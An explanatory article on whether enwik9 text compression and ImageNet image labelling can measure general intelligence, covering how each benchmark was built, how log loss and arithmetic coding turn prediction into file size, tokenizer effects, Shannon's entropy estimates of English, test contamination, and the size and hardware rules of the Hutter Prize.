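# Measuring general intelligence with enwik9 text prediction and ImageNet labelling

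## The two benchmarks and the meanings of general intelligence

Enwik9 and ImageNet are long-established tests in artificial intelligence. Enwik9 is the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia text dump of 3 March 2006, and researchers use it to measure how well a program predicts text. ImageNet is a large set of photographs, each labelled with a class name, and researchers use it to measure how well a program names what a photograph shows.

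Enwik9 text prediction and ImageNet labelling are both benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of predictive tasks, standard datasets, scoring metrics and a public leaderboard. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which developers do whatever they like with a training set and their models are ranked on a separate test set. ImageNet follows this procedure, but enwik9 contestants have the whole file from the start, and the rules discourage copying it by counting the program's size as part of the score.

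Suppose a laboratory describes its new system as a general intelligence, and an outside tester has only the enwik9 Wikipedia file and a folder of ImageNet photographs to check the claim. The tester can run the system on both and record two scores, one for predicting the text and one for labelling the photographs. It isn't obvious whether those scores would support the claim. That depends first on what the file and the folder contain.

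### The Wikipedia file

Matt Mahoney, the computer scientist who chose enwik9, counted 243,426 titles in it. Of these, 85,560 are redirects, which send a reader from one title to another, and the other 157,866 are regular articles. The file starts in roughly alphabetical order, with a redirect to the Ada programming language followed by the article on anarchism. Near the middle, there is a long run of articles on American towns, which are so alike that a program apparently generated them from census tables. An ordinary compressor shrinks this stretch far more than the rest.

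*Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the question-and-answer page of the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress enwik9, puts clean text at about 75% of the file. The remaining 25% is tables, hyperlinks and XML, the system of tags that marks where each article, title and date begins and ends. Mahoney got a similar figure with a filter that drops the tables, citations and markup, keeps what a visitor to the page would read, and spells out the digits. The result was 71.5% of the original size. The markup is also prominent in a count of the file's words and symbols. The space is the most common, at 139 million, followed by the two square brackets, which Wikipedia uses for links, at about 20 million each, compared with 6.5 million for "the".

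Early in the article on anarchism, for example, the program has read a definition as far as "is the belief that rulers are unnecessary and should b". It has to give a probability to every character that could come next, after which it receives the true character and moves on to the next. An "e" is almost certain here, and so is the space after it. The following character is harder to predict, because "should be" could lead to "abolished", "resisted" or many other words, and a good program spreads its probabilities over the plausible ones. In the raw file, the word "rulers" also has pairs of apostrophes around it, which produce italics on the page, and the program has to predict those too.

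A program that assigns probabilities to text in this way is a language model. Mahoney's usual example is speech recognition. "Recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound much the same, and a machine needs a language model to pick the likelier phrase. Today's chatbots are built on very large language models. Developers train these models to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text from across the internet, and users can then prompt them to attempt almost any task, as Hardt explains in an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems under the same title as the book.

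Some words take more knowledge to predict than others. The Hutter Prize organisers illustrate this by blanking out twelve words in a passage about markup languages. Someone who knows no English could fill two gaps before "documents" with "HTML" and "XML", because the same pair appears before "documents" earlier in the passage. Predicting "represented" requires some grammar. Another gap is for the number of types of reference, and filling it requires counting the types listed later in the sentence. Predicting "SGML", an older markup language, probably requires specialist knowledge.

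Before enwik9 existed, Mahoney (1999) proposed compression as a test of intelligence in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*. The test was meant to replace Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart, with something easier to run and more objective. Mahoney thought that answering "What are roses?" and completing "Roses are" require the same knowledge of the world. In an online forum on compression, Jim Bowery later suggested using Wikipedia as the text, and Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, put up the prize money.

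Mahoney explains the other choices in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*. Wikipedia covers a vast body of knowledge, and its many editors have corrected most of the errors. English was the most widely used language on the internet and in Wikipedia, and Mahoney admits to a bias in its favour. A gigabyte is roughly the amount of language a person takes in and produces over a lifetime. At one bit per character, a gigabyte of text also compresses to 10⁹ bits, which matches the memory of the machine that Turing predicted in 1950 would pass the imitation game within fifty years. Mahoney feared that with a much bigger file, a program could judge a phrase by counting how often it had occurred, where a person would apply grammar and sense.

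Mahoney chose text without pictures because he wanted to evaluate language models, and expected that a mixture of text, images and sound would push contestants to bundle together a separate model for each kind of data. The Hutter Prize organisers add that novels are full of visual descriptions, and cite the blind and deaf writer Helen Keller as evidence of how much a mind can learn through language. Keller is a weaker example than they suggest, since touch, taste and smell still tied many of her words to things. They argue more convincingly that video would have run to terabytes and that contestants would have spent most of their effort on modelling physics.

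### The photographs

ImageNet began as an attempt to collect pictures for most of the nouns in English. Jia Deng and colleagues took the nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges groups of synonyms in a hierarchy from general to specific. By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Most researchers now use "ImageNet" to mean a much smaller part of it, the 1,000 classes that the organisers of an annual competition chose for their image classification task.

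To find pictures for each class, the builders searched several image search engines for its name and synonyms. For "whippet" they also tried "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they repeated their searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, then read a definition of the class and voted on whether each picture matched it. The builders included a picture only if a convincing majority said it did. Agreeing that a picture showed a Burmese cat might take five voters, more than agreeing that it showed a cat.

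For the first competition, in 2010, the organisers chose classes at random from ImageNet's headings and removed the more obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 of them, because a new task required systems to mark where the object was in the picture, and some classes, such as "New Zealand beach", could not be clearly boxed. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with breeds of dog, to test whether systems could make fine distinctions, and they have kept that list since. No class may include another, so the list has 120 breeds of dog but no general "dog" class. The other classes include T-shirt, spiderweb, manhole cover, barbershop, hay and poncho. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the motivation for the exact choice "not entirely clear".

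Since 2012 the competition's data has consisted of 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (fifty for each class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers did not release. This scale was a major reason ImageNet became the standard test of computer vision. PASCAL VOC, the competition it was modelled on, had 20 classes and 19,737 images in 2010, while ImageNet had 1,000 classes and 1,461,406 images in its first year. Developers could train far larger systems on ImageNet, and the yearly contest, which drew entrants from more than fifty institutions, let them compare results on equal terms.

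Russakovsky and colleagues called ImageNet the standard benchmark for large-scale object recognition in 2014. Although they organised it themselves, later accounts support their claim. Hardt's essay describes ImageNet as central to the advances neural networks brought to image classification in the 2010s. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) write in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that accuracy on its validation images is still the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition.

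An item of this task is a single photograph. Volkov and colleagues reproduce one of a desk, on which a person would notice a keyboard, a mobile phone and a computer mouse, with a sweatshirt and a window shade also in view. The system has to choose one of the 1,000 names, and the answer on file is "computer mouse". "Desk" is also on the list and also true of the picture, but under the original labels it earns nothing. (Volkov and colleagues, who relabelled the validation images, judge about 12% of the original labels to be simply wrong.)

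For most of ImageNet's history, the systems tested on this task were image classifiers, which take a picture and return one of the 1,000 names. Researchers now also test multimodal models on it. These are large language models that accept images as well as text and answer in text, so a tester can show one the desk and ask in ordinary words which class name fits.

### What people mean by general intelligence

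The Hutter Prize announcement, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, calls intelligence "a slippery concept", and researchers who describe a system as generally intelligent may mean quite different things.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...", based on what psychologists' definitions have in common. They use "agent" for anything that acts on its surroundings and receives observations and rewards in return. An environment can be as simple as a game of guessing coin tosses. They also express the definition as a formula.

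In 2019, François Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*. By this definition, if two systems reach the same skill at an unfamiliar task, the system that needed less prior knowledge and experience is more intelligent. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests based on this idea, therefore defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

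Other recent definitions of AGI are about breadth. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which they divide into ten equally weighted areas, including mathematics, memory, and visual and auditory processing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers characterise AI systems, similarly grades generality by breadth. Its upper levels run from success in several kinds of task to success in the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

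### Two unlike scores

Whichever of these the laboratory had in mind, the two results are hard to combine into a single score. On enwik9, a program uses its predictions to compress the text, and the score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program needed to restore the original. The best total on the public leaderboard, Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, was about 107 million bytes in March 2026. The ImageNet score is the percentage of the 50,000 validation photographs for which a system gives the expected name, so 45,000 correct answers score 90%. A lower score is better on enwik9 and a higher one on ImageNet, and there is no natural way to convert megabytes into percentage points.

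Both tests were also designed around specialised systems. Mahoney concedes that the rules allow a compressor that handles only enwik9 and enwik8 (its first 100,000,000 bytes) and returns an error for every other file. A typical ImageNet classifier has learned from 1.28 million labelled photographs to choose from a fixed list of names. Neither system can do the other's task. A multimodal model can process both the text and the photographs, but the scoring rules date from 2006 and 2010, when the tests' designers were comparing each kind of system only with others of its kind.

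## How text prediction is scored as file size

Mahoney set up the enwik9 benchmark to test prediction, but it is scored by file size. Any program that predicts text can also compress it, and better predictions give a smaller file. Compression saves space by using short codes for common symbols and long codes for rare ones, as Morse code does with a single dot for "e". Choosing those lengths well requires estimating how likely each symbol is, which a language model does.

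### Log loss and code length

If a program gives probability p to the character that comes next, the ideal code for that character is −log₂ p bits long. A character with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/4 takes two. Researchers call this length the log loss of the prediction. In the article on anarchism, after "should b", a program might give "e" a probability of 0.98, and the "e" then takes only 0.03 bits. A character with a probability of 0.001 would take about 10 bits. A character with probability zero has no code, so a compressor has to give some probability to every character that might occur.

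Log loss depends on the program's confidence as well as its first choice. Suppose the next character is "e" and two programs both rank it first, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.6. A test that counted correct guesses would give them the same score, but the first program takes 0.15 bits to encode the "e" and the second takes 0.74.

The code length of a whole text is the sum of the costs of its characters:

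L(x₁ … xₙ) = Σᵢ −log₂ P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the program gave the i-th character after reading the earlier ones. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the entire text, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers train large language models to minimise this same quantity. Training therefore makes the model a good compressor, even if nobody uses it to compress files.

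### Arithmetic coding by hand

The formula gives fractions of a bit, but a file can only contain whole bits. Huffman coding, an older method, gives every symbol its own code, so even a near-certain symbol takes at least one bit. Coding enwik9 this way, one byte at a time, would take at least 125 million bytes, more than the best total on the leaderboard. Arithmetic coding avoids the problem by turning the whole message into a single number between 0 and 1.

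For example, a model of a two-letter alphabet might always give "a" a probability of 0.75 and "b" a probability of 0.25. To encode "aab", the program starts with the interval from 0 to 1. At each step, it divides the current interval in proportion to the probabilities, giving the lower three-quarters to "a" and the upper quarter to "b", and keeps the part for the actual letter.

| Letters encoded | Interval | Width |
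|---|---|---|
| none | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 to 0.75 | 0.75 |
| aa | 0 to 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| aab | 0.421875 to 0.5625 | 0.140625 |

Each interval includes its lower end and excludes its upper end. The final interval's width is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.140625, which is the probability of the message, so the message's ideal compressed length is −log₂ 0.140625, or about 2.83 bits.

The program now needs a string of binary digits such that every number beginning with them lies inside the interval. In binary, 0.0111 is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, or 0.4375, and every number that begins with those digits lies between 0.4375 and 0.5. Three digits aren't enough, because numbers that begin 0.011 start at 0.375, which is too low, and numbers that begin 0.100 run up to 0.625, which is too high. The code for "aab" is therefore 0111.

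A message of three letters from a two-letter alphabet can be written in three bits, so four is a poor result. But the rounding happens only once, at the end of the message, and always adds less than two bits, which makes no practical difference on a file the size of enwik9.

To recover the message, the decoder uses the same model and reads 0111 as 0.4375. This is below 0.75, so the first letter is "a". The interval from 0 to 0.75 divides at 0.5625, and 0.4375 is in the lower part, so the second letter is also "a". The interval from 0 to 0.5625 divides at 0.421875, and 0.4375 is in the upper part, so the third letter is "b". The decoder also needs a stopping rule, because further letters would fit the same number. *Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression* (Witten, Neal and Cleary, 1987) adds a symbol that marks the end. For enwik9, the decoder could stop after a billion bytes.

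Witten and colleagues encode the message "eaii!" in decimal digits as an example. With their first table of probabilities, the ideal length is 4.22 digits and the actual code takes five. With a table that matches how often each symbol occurs in the message, the ideal length is 2.89 digits and the actual code takes three. The coding method is the same in both cases, so the whole saving comes from better probabilities. This is why Mahoney can treat a compression contest as a contest between language models.

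A strong enwik9 compressor updates its probabilities after every character. The decoder can compute the same probabilities because it has already recovered all the earlier text. The two calculations must agree exactly, since a tiny difference could put the encoded number on the wrong side of the boundary between two characters and garble everything after it.

### Turning a compressor into a predictor

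The conversion also works in the other direction. Suppose a compressor shrinks a text to 8,000 bits. With an "e" added to the end, the text takes 8,001 bits, and with a "q" it takes 8,009. Since a cost of k bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ᵏ, the compressor has in effect given "e" a probability of 1/2 and "q" a probability of 1/512. In general:

P(next character is c) = 2^(length of text − length of text followed by c)

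Practical compressors give rather crude probabilities this way. Many write their output in whole bytes, so several characters may appear to need the same number of bytes, and the probabilities must be rescaled to add up to 1. Delétang and colleagues still used the rule to make gzip, an ordinary file compressor, generate continuations of data. An enwik9 entry therefore implies a set of predictions, even if its programmer never thought of it as a language model.

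### Bits per byte, perplexity and tokens

Bits per byte is the code length in bits divided by the number of bytes in the original text. At one bit per byte, enwik9 compresses to 125 million bytes. Several of the results below come from *About the Test Data* (Mahoney, 2006), which also calculates how far the file would shrink under very simple models.

| Method | Size of enwik9 (million bytes) | Bits per byte |
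|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1,000 | 8.00 |
| Frequency of each byte | 645 | 5.16 |
| Frequency of each word, with the dictionary included | 408 | 3.26 |
| Zip | 310 | 2.48 |
| ppmd, which predicts from the preceding characters | 184 | 1.47 |
| Best leaderboard total, March 2026 | 107 | 0.86 |

A program that gave every correct byte a probability of 55% would compress the text to 0.86 bits per byte. Real programs give some correct bytes a probability near 100% and others a much lower one.

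Developers of large language models usually report the average loss per token in nats, which use the natural logarithm instead of log₂. One nat is about 1.443 bits, so a loss of 2.0 nats per token is about 2.89 bits per token. If a token covers four bytes on average, this comes to 0.72 bits per byte, or about 90 million bytes for enwik9, not counting the size of the model.

Perplexity expresses the same result as 2 raised to the average code length in bits, or e raised to the loss in nats. A loss of 2.0 nats per token gives a perplexity of 7.4, which is equivalent to choosing between 7.4 equally likely tokens each time. Some papers, such as *zip2zip* (2025), report perplexity per byte, which would be 1.65 for this model. A perplexity is therefore hard to interpret without its unit.

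Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues (2023), in *LLMZip*, made this kind of conversion for LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. They tested it on text8, a cleaned-up extract from the start of enwik9 with only lower-case letters and spaces. Each token covered about 4.6 characters, and the average came to 0.71 bits per character. The model had probably seen Wikipedia in training, and on a newly released book the average rose to 0.84 bits per character.

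Loss and perplexity per token aren't comparable between models that divide text differently. The tokenizer, the part of a language model that cuts text into tokens, might produce four-byte tokens in one model and two-byte tokens in another. If both models compress enwik9 to 90 million bytes, the first has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and a perplexity of 7.4. The second makes twice as many predictions with half the loss on each, so its loss is 1.0 nat per token and its perplexity is 2.7. The second model looks far better by these measures, though both compress the text equally well. *Objective vs. Search* (2026), a study of tokenizers, describes this as a bias against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

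*Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a tester gives a model text in a script absent from its training data. The tokenizer breaks the text into very small pieces, down to single bytes. The larger number of tokens lowers the perplexity, even though the model has not learned the language.

Bits per byte avoids this error because the number of bytes in a text is the same for every model. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that the measure still depends on the tokenizer, although many researchers say it doesn't. The paper considers untrained models that give every token the same probability. With 256 single-byte tokens, such a model needs 8 bits per byte. With 24,000 tokens, it needs 14.6 bits per token, or about 3.6 bits per byte if the tokens average four bytes. The second model scores better only because its tokenizer already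 contains information about which strings are common. Two published tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000, differed by 0.88 bits per byte in this test, slightly more than the entire score of the best enwik9 entry.

This is legitimate in a file-size contest, because the tokenizer is part of the compressor and the file does come out smaller. The finding matters when someone compares two language models by their bits per byte and attributes the whole difference to what the models learned.

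### How small the file could get

In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that if a source produces symbols at random with known probabilities, no code can use fewer bits per symbol on average than the source's entropy. Entropy is the probability-weighted average of −log₂ p over the symbols the source might produce. For the two-letter alphabet above, it is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or 0.81 bits per letter. A program that wrongly treated the two letters as equally likely would use 1 bit per letter, which is 0.19 bits above the limit.

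A program's score on enwik9 combines the unpredictability of the text with the program's own errors, and nobody can separate the two because nobody knows the true probabilities of English. A good language model provides an upper limit on the entropy, and that limit keeps falling. Shannon had thought that the benefit of more context would level off at around 100 characters. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that for web pages and Wikipedia articles the number of bits needed per character was still falling after several thousand characters of context, although poems seemed to reach a plateau.

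Entropy is an average over everything a source could produce, but enwik9 is a single file. The corresponding compression limit for a single file is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The first thousand digits of π look random, but a short program can calculate them. Mahoney's harder example is a file of a billion zero bytes encrypted with the key "foobar". The file has a short description, but anyone without the key would find it incompressible. The choice of programming language makes only a limited difference to the length of the shortest program, because adding a translator of fixed size lets a program written in one language run in another.

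No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every file, and Mahoney gives a short proof. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write a second program that goes through all possible strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity of at least 10,000 bits. The second program can be made shorter than this threshold, because raising the threshold to a million or a billion bits adds only a few digits to the program. It would then print a string that, by definition, no program that short can print, so the first program cannot exist.

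Each leaderboard entry therefore sets an upper limit on the complexity of enwik9, but cannot rule out a smaller size. According to the Hutter Prize's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, contestants who reached the true minimum would never know that they had. The page also suggests that if the universe follows simple computable laws, a program of a few kilobytes might produce enwik9 by simulating the universe and finding the file in it. Nobody could run such a program, so the theoretical minimum may be far smaller than anything a contestant could achieve.

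### The 75 million bytes attributed to humans

The Hutter Prize organisers also estimate that humans "might be able to compress enwik9 down to 75MB". If this were right, the best programs would still be well short of humans at predicting text. The number comes from an experiment in Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, which predates Wikipedia.

Shannon took passages from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian* and reduced them to 27 symbols, the 26 letters (ignoring case) and the space. The subject read part of a passage, then guessed the next letter until they got it right. With 100 letters of context, the first guess was correct 80 times out of 100, and the second was correct another seven times.

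The list of guess numbers contains the same information as the text. Shannon imagined a twin of the subject, "mathematically, not just biologically identical", who would make the same guesses in the same order and could use the numbers to recover every letter. Most of the numbers are 1, so the list compresses well. If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, encoding the list takes −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ bits per letter. This is an upper bound on the entropy, and it came to 1.3 bits. Shannon also derived a lower bound, Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i, which came to 0.6 bits.

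The bounds differ because the number of guesses doesn't show how confident the subject was. A correct first guess could have seemed 99% likely or only 30%. The entropy would equal the lower bound only if the subject always thought a few letters equally likely and ruled out all the others. Mahoney calls this "obviously not the case" in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*. Mahoney had a compression program, whose true code length was known, play the same guessing game on a Thomas Hardy novel. The true figure was always between Shannon's bounds and moved towards the lower one as the program read more text. From this Mahoney estimated that English has an entropy of 1.1 bits per character or less.

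At the lower bound of 0.6 bits per character, a billion characters take 0.6 × 10⁹ bits, or 75 million bytes. At the upper bound of 1.3 bits per character, they take 162.5 million bytes. The best program's total of 107 million bytes lies between the two, so the same experiment could support either the claim that machines have overtaken people on this task or the claim that they haven't. Mahoney (2006) reported in *Analysis of dataset in the large text compression benchmark* that a compressor called paq8h had already reached 1.18 bits per character on enwik9.

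Shannon's experiment was also tiny. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii report in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (2019) that, by one account, his wife was the only subject. They repeated the experiment online with 683 people and sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and estimated 1.22 bits per character after extrapolating to unlimited context. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King had instead asked people to bet on the next letter, to show how confident they were. Their twelve subjects' results for Malone's book ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. Mahoney thinks betting makes the entropy look too high, because people overrate unlikely events.

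*Entropy of Ukrainian* (Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) analysed guesses from 184 volunteers, and its estimate depended heavily on which sessions were counted. The upper bound was 1.83 bits per character with nearly all the sessions included and 0.33 with only the best tenth. The published figure of 1.20 comes from the best 35%. Discarding poor sessions makes some sense because bored volunteers reveal little about the language, but some of the best scores may come from looking the sentences up online, which some participants reported they could do. The best language models scored about 0.7 bits per character on the same sentences.

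These figures are also hard to apply to enwik9 because the people in these experiments never had to predict capital letters, commas, digits or square brackets. Mahoney estimates that capitals and punctuation alone add about 0.25 bits per character for good compressors. Adding this to Shannon's lower bound gives 0.85 bits per character, or about 106 million bytes, which is almost exactly the best program's total.

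The markup could move the figure in either direction. Much of it is repetitive, and a person who had learned the format would soon predict the tags almost perfectly. Other parts are close to arbitrary, such as the revision number 42136831 at the start of the article on anarchism. Eight unpredictable digits would take 27 bits to encode, the same as 44 letters at Shannon's lower bound. When Mahoney removed the markup and other clutter, most compressors achieved a ratio within 3% of their ratio on the original file. Mahoney took this as a sign that the entropy of enwik9 is at most 5% higher than that of plain English. But he tested programs, which can store every table and tag they have processed, and people's memories are much less exact.

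Mahoney noted in 2006 that nobody had measured how well people predict this file. Betting would measure this most directly, but Mahoney recalled that Cover and King's betting method had taken several people several hours for a single sentence.

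## Guarding against memorised answers

If only the compressed file counted, anyone could get a perfect score on enwik9 without predicting any text. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* describes how a contestant could write a one-gigabyte "decompressor" that contains the entire text and prints it from an empty file, for a score of zero bytes.

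A large language model can memorise test answers without anyone intending it. Enwik9 has been public since 2006, and anyone has been able to download the ImageNet validation photographs and their labels for more than a decade. Developers train models on text and pictures from across the web, so the training data may include the test questions and answers, a problem researchers call contamination. It is hard to avoid for Wikipedia text. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, whose developers reported that its training data contained almost all of the language-modelling benchmarks based on Wikipedia.

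Training on the text can improve a model's predictions even if the model can't reproduce it word for word. After "rulers are unnecessary and should be", a model not trained on the article on anarchism might give "abolished" a probability of 0.1. A model trained on it several times might give 0.6, which would save 2.6 bits. The compressed file size doesn't show how much of the saving came from general patterns in English and how much from memorising the article.

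Some contests guard against memorised answers by counting the size of everything a program stores against its score. Others test systems on material that the contestants could not have seen.

### Paying for the model

The Hutter Prize is based on a two-part code. The sender first writes down a model M, and then the data X, encoded with the model's predictions. The receiver reads the model and uses it to decode the rest. The total length in bits is:

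C(M) + log₂(1 / P(X | M))

C(M) is the number of bits needed to store the model, and P(X | M) is the probability the model gives to the data. The one-gigabyte decompressor gives enwik9 a probability of 1, so the data needs no additional bits, but the model takes up 8 billion bits. A program that treats all bytes as equally likely is tiny, but the data then takes up 8 billion bits, so neither approach saves space. A better model lies between these extremes, and anything it stores about the text has to save more bits than it takes up.

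The model's full size has to count. If only half of it counted, contestants could move a compressed file of 107 million bytes into the program and have it count as 53.5 million. Counting a model's parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) instead of its bytes would be even easier to exploit because, as the Hutter Prize organisers point out, a single number with enough digits can contain the whole of enwik9.

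Large language models do very badly under this rule. Chinchilla, one of the models that Delétang and colleagues tested as compressors, has 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 140 GB, so even with perfect predictions the total would be 140 times the size of the 1 GB uncompressed text. A model that predicted every byte perfectly would have to be smaller than 107 MB, or about 54 million two-byte parameters, to beat the best total on Mahoney's leaderboard.

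### Learning while encoding

Contestants can avoid paying for a trained model by never sending one. In online coding, also called prequential coding, the model learns from the text as it goes:

1. The encoder and the decoder start with identical untrained models.
2. The encoder uses its model's current predictions to encode the next piece of text.
3. The encoder then trains its model on that piece.
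4. The decoder, whose model makes the same predictions, recovers the piece and trains on it in the same way, so the two models remain identical.

For example, a program might encode "aaaaaaab" by counting the letters it has seen so far. It adds one to each count, so that neither letter ever has a probability of zero.

| Next letter | Earlier letters | Probability given to it | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
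| a | none | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| a | 1 a | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| a | 2 a's | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| a | 3 a's | 4/5 | 0.32 |
| a | 4 a's | 5/6 | 0.26 |
| a | 5 a's | 6/7 | 0.22 |
| a | 6 a's | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| b | 7 a's | 1/9 | 3.17 |

The total is 6.17 bits. With a two-part code, the sender would count the letters in advance and use fixed probabilities of 7/8 for "a" and 1/8 for "b", so the letters would take only 4.35 bits. But the receiver would also need the number of a's, which could be anything from 0 to 8 and takes another 3.17 bits to send, for a total of 7.52 bits. The trained model predicts the letters better, but here that saves only 1.82 bits, less than the 3.17 bits needed to send the model.

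Memorising earlier text is of little use in online coding, because the program must encode each piece before it can learn from it. Storing the first half of enwik9 helps with the second half only where the model has found something the two have in common. The drawback is that the total code length includes the model's poor early predictions, so it reflects how fast the model learns as well as how well it predicts in the end. The first "a" takes a full bit to encode and the seventh only 0.19.

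The program at the top of Mahoney's leaderboard, nncp, works this way. Fabrice Bellard built it around a Transformer, the type of neural network used in most large language models. *NNCP v2* (Bellard, 2021) describes an earlier version whose larger model had 187 million parameters. At two bytes each, these would take up 374 MB, more than three times the size of the compressed file. The program doesn't store them. It starts from fixed initial values and takes a training step after each small batch of symbols. Every 500,000 symbols, it also retrains on the previous 10 million, which the decoder has already recovered.

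The current version, nncp 3.2, compresses enwik9 to 106,632,363 bytes and needs a decompression program of 628,955 bytes, only 0.6% of the total. But the decoder has to repeat the entire training, which takes about 66 hours. Bellard warns that the encoder's and decoder's models are guaranteed to stay identical only on the same hardware and software.

### Two contests on the same file

Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark leaderboard and the Hutter Prize both use enwik9 and add the size of the decompressor to the size of the compressed file, but they have different rules and leaders.

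| | Large Text Compression Benchmark | Hutter Prize |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Compressed file and decompressor | Compressed file, decompressor and compressor |
| Hardware | No effect on the ranking | One CPU core, under 10 GB of memory, no graphics processors |
| Time | No effect on the ranking | About 50 hours on the test machine |
| Reward | None | A share of €500,000 in proportion to the improvement |
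| Leader | nncp, 107,261,318 bytes | fx2-cmix, 110,793,128 bytes |

Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll won the Hutter Prize in September 2024 with *fx2-cmix*. Their entry was 1.59% smaller than the previous record and earned them €7,950. Mahoney lists *fx2-cmix* at 110,351,665 bytes, the size of the self-extracting archive, which is a single file containing the compressed text and the program that restores it. The Hutter Prize also counts the compressor that made the archive. The project page lists the compressor at 441,463 bytes, which brings the total to 110,793,128 bytes.

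The organisers count the compressor's size because a contestant could otherwise compress the text in advance and submit a "compressor" that ignores its input and writes out the finished archive it contains. Counting both programs also discourages contestants from filling them with hand-made word lists, since each list would add two or three times its size to the total.

The output of nncp is small enough to win the prize. Its total would be about 107.9 million bytes even with its program counted twice, and the next winner needs fewer than 109,685,197. But Bellard ran the 2021 version on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip developers use to train large neural networks, which the prize's rules forbid. The organisers say that large Transformers trained online are still too slow for enwik9 under their limits. The second program on Mahoney's list, cmix, uses about 31 GB of memory and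 takes a week.

The Hutter Prize organisers want to reward ideas, and fear that without limits on computing the prize would go to whoever spent the most on it. One of their most successful early contestants had no computer with a gigabyte of memory, and the nearest with half that was a twenty-minute bicycle ride away. The organisers also argue that GPUs favour methods that repeat one operation on many numbers at once, and so discourage people from trying other methods.

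In late April 2026, fx2-cmix was still the latest winner on the Hutter Prize page. Neither cmix-lex, by Ibrahim Marcouch, nor cmix-obias, which builds on it, had won by then. The page for cmix-obias describes it as a submission and gives no total size, but mentions a small neural network, trained in advance, with 23,002 bytes of weights (parameters). These bytes count towards the total, so including the network reduces the total only if it shrinks the compressed enwik9 by more than that.

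A contestant can still use outside knowledge while adding little to the size of the entry. Orav and Knoll improved compression by placing similar articles close together, in an order they worked out with a commercial model that turns the meaning of a text into a list of numbers. The compressor has to contain the order, but not the model. The Hutter Prize rules forbid a decompressor from secretly receiving outside information, but the score can't include what the developers learned while writing the decompressor.

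Contestants may also tune their programs to enwik9. In his talk *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) suggested that recent entries are probably heavily overfitted to enwik9, meaning that they exploit quirks of this file that other text doesn't share. The organisers accept that the top programs may be somewhat tuned, but they expect the biggest gains to come from programs that learn rules from the data, which would also work on other text. A small total on enwik9 only proves that someone has found a short description of that file, so running the winning programs on a different billion bytes of Wikipedia would be a good way to find out who is right.

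### The models that the charge excludes

The essayist Gwern thinks the Hutter Prize has become irrelevant to modern AI because it counts a model's size towards the score. In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, Gwern agrees that this rule stops memorisation, since moving the answers from the compressed file into the model doesn't reduce the total size. But the most capable models are now very large, and none of them can save enough space on a 1 GB test to offset its own size.

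Gwern writes that a model like GPT-5 ends up "stupider than a cat" when its size counts against its score. Gwern gives the example of a model that is 1 TB larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits on every byte of text. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so the larger model would break even only after 8 × 10¹⁴ bytes (800 TB) of text, which is 800,000 times the length of enwik9. On enwik9 itself, it would save 1.25 MB.

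Hutter replies that the big models may look better only because they have already seen the test. If they really are better, he argues, their developers should train them online or test them on "larger corpora that are a more comprehensive sample of human knowledge".

The success of nncp shows that online training can work. But a network that starts untrained and reads only one gigabyte can't learn what a chatbot learns from thousands of gigabytes, so online training on enwik9 tests the learning method rather than the finished chatbot.

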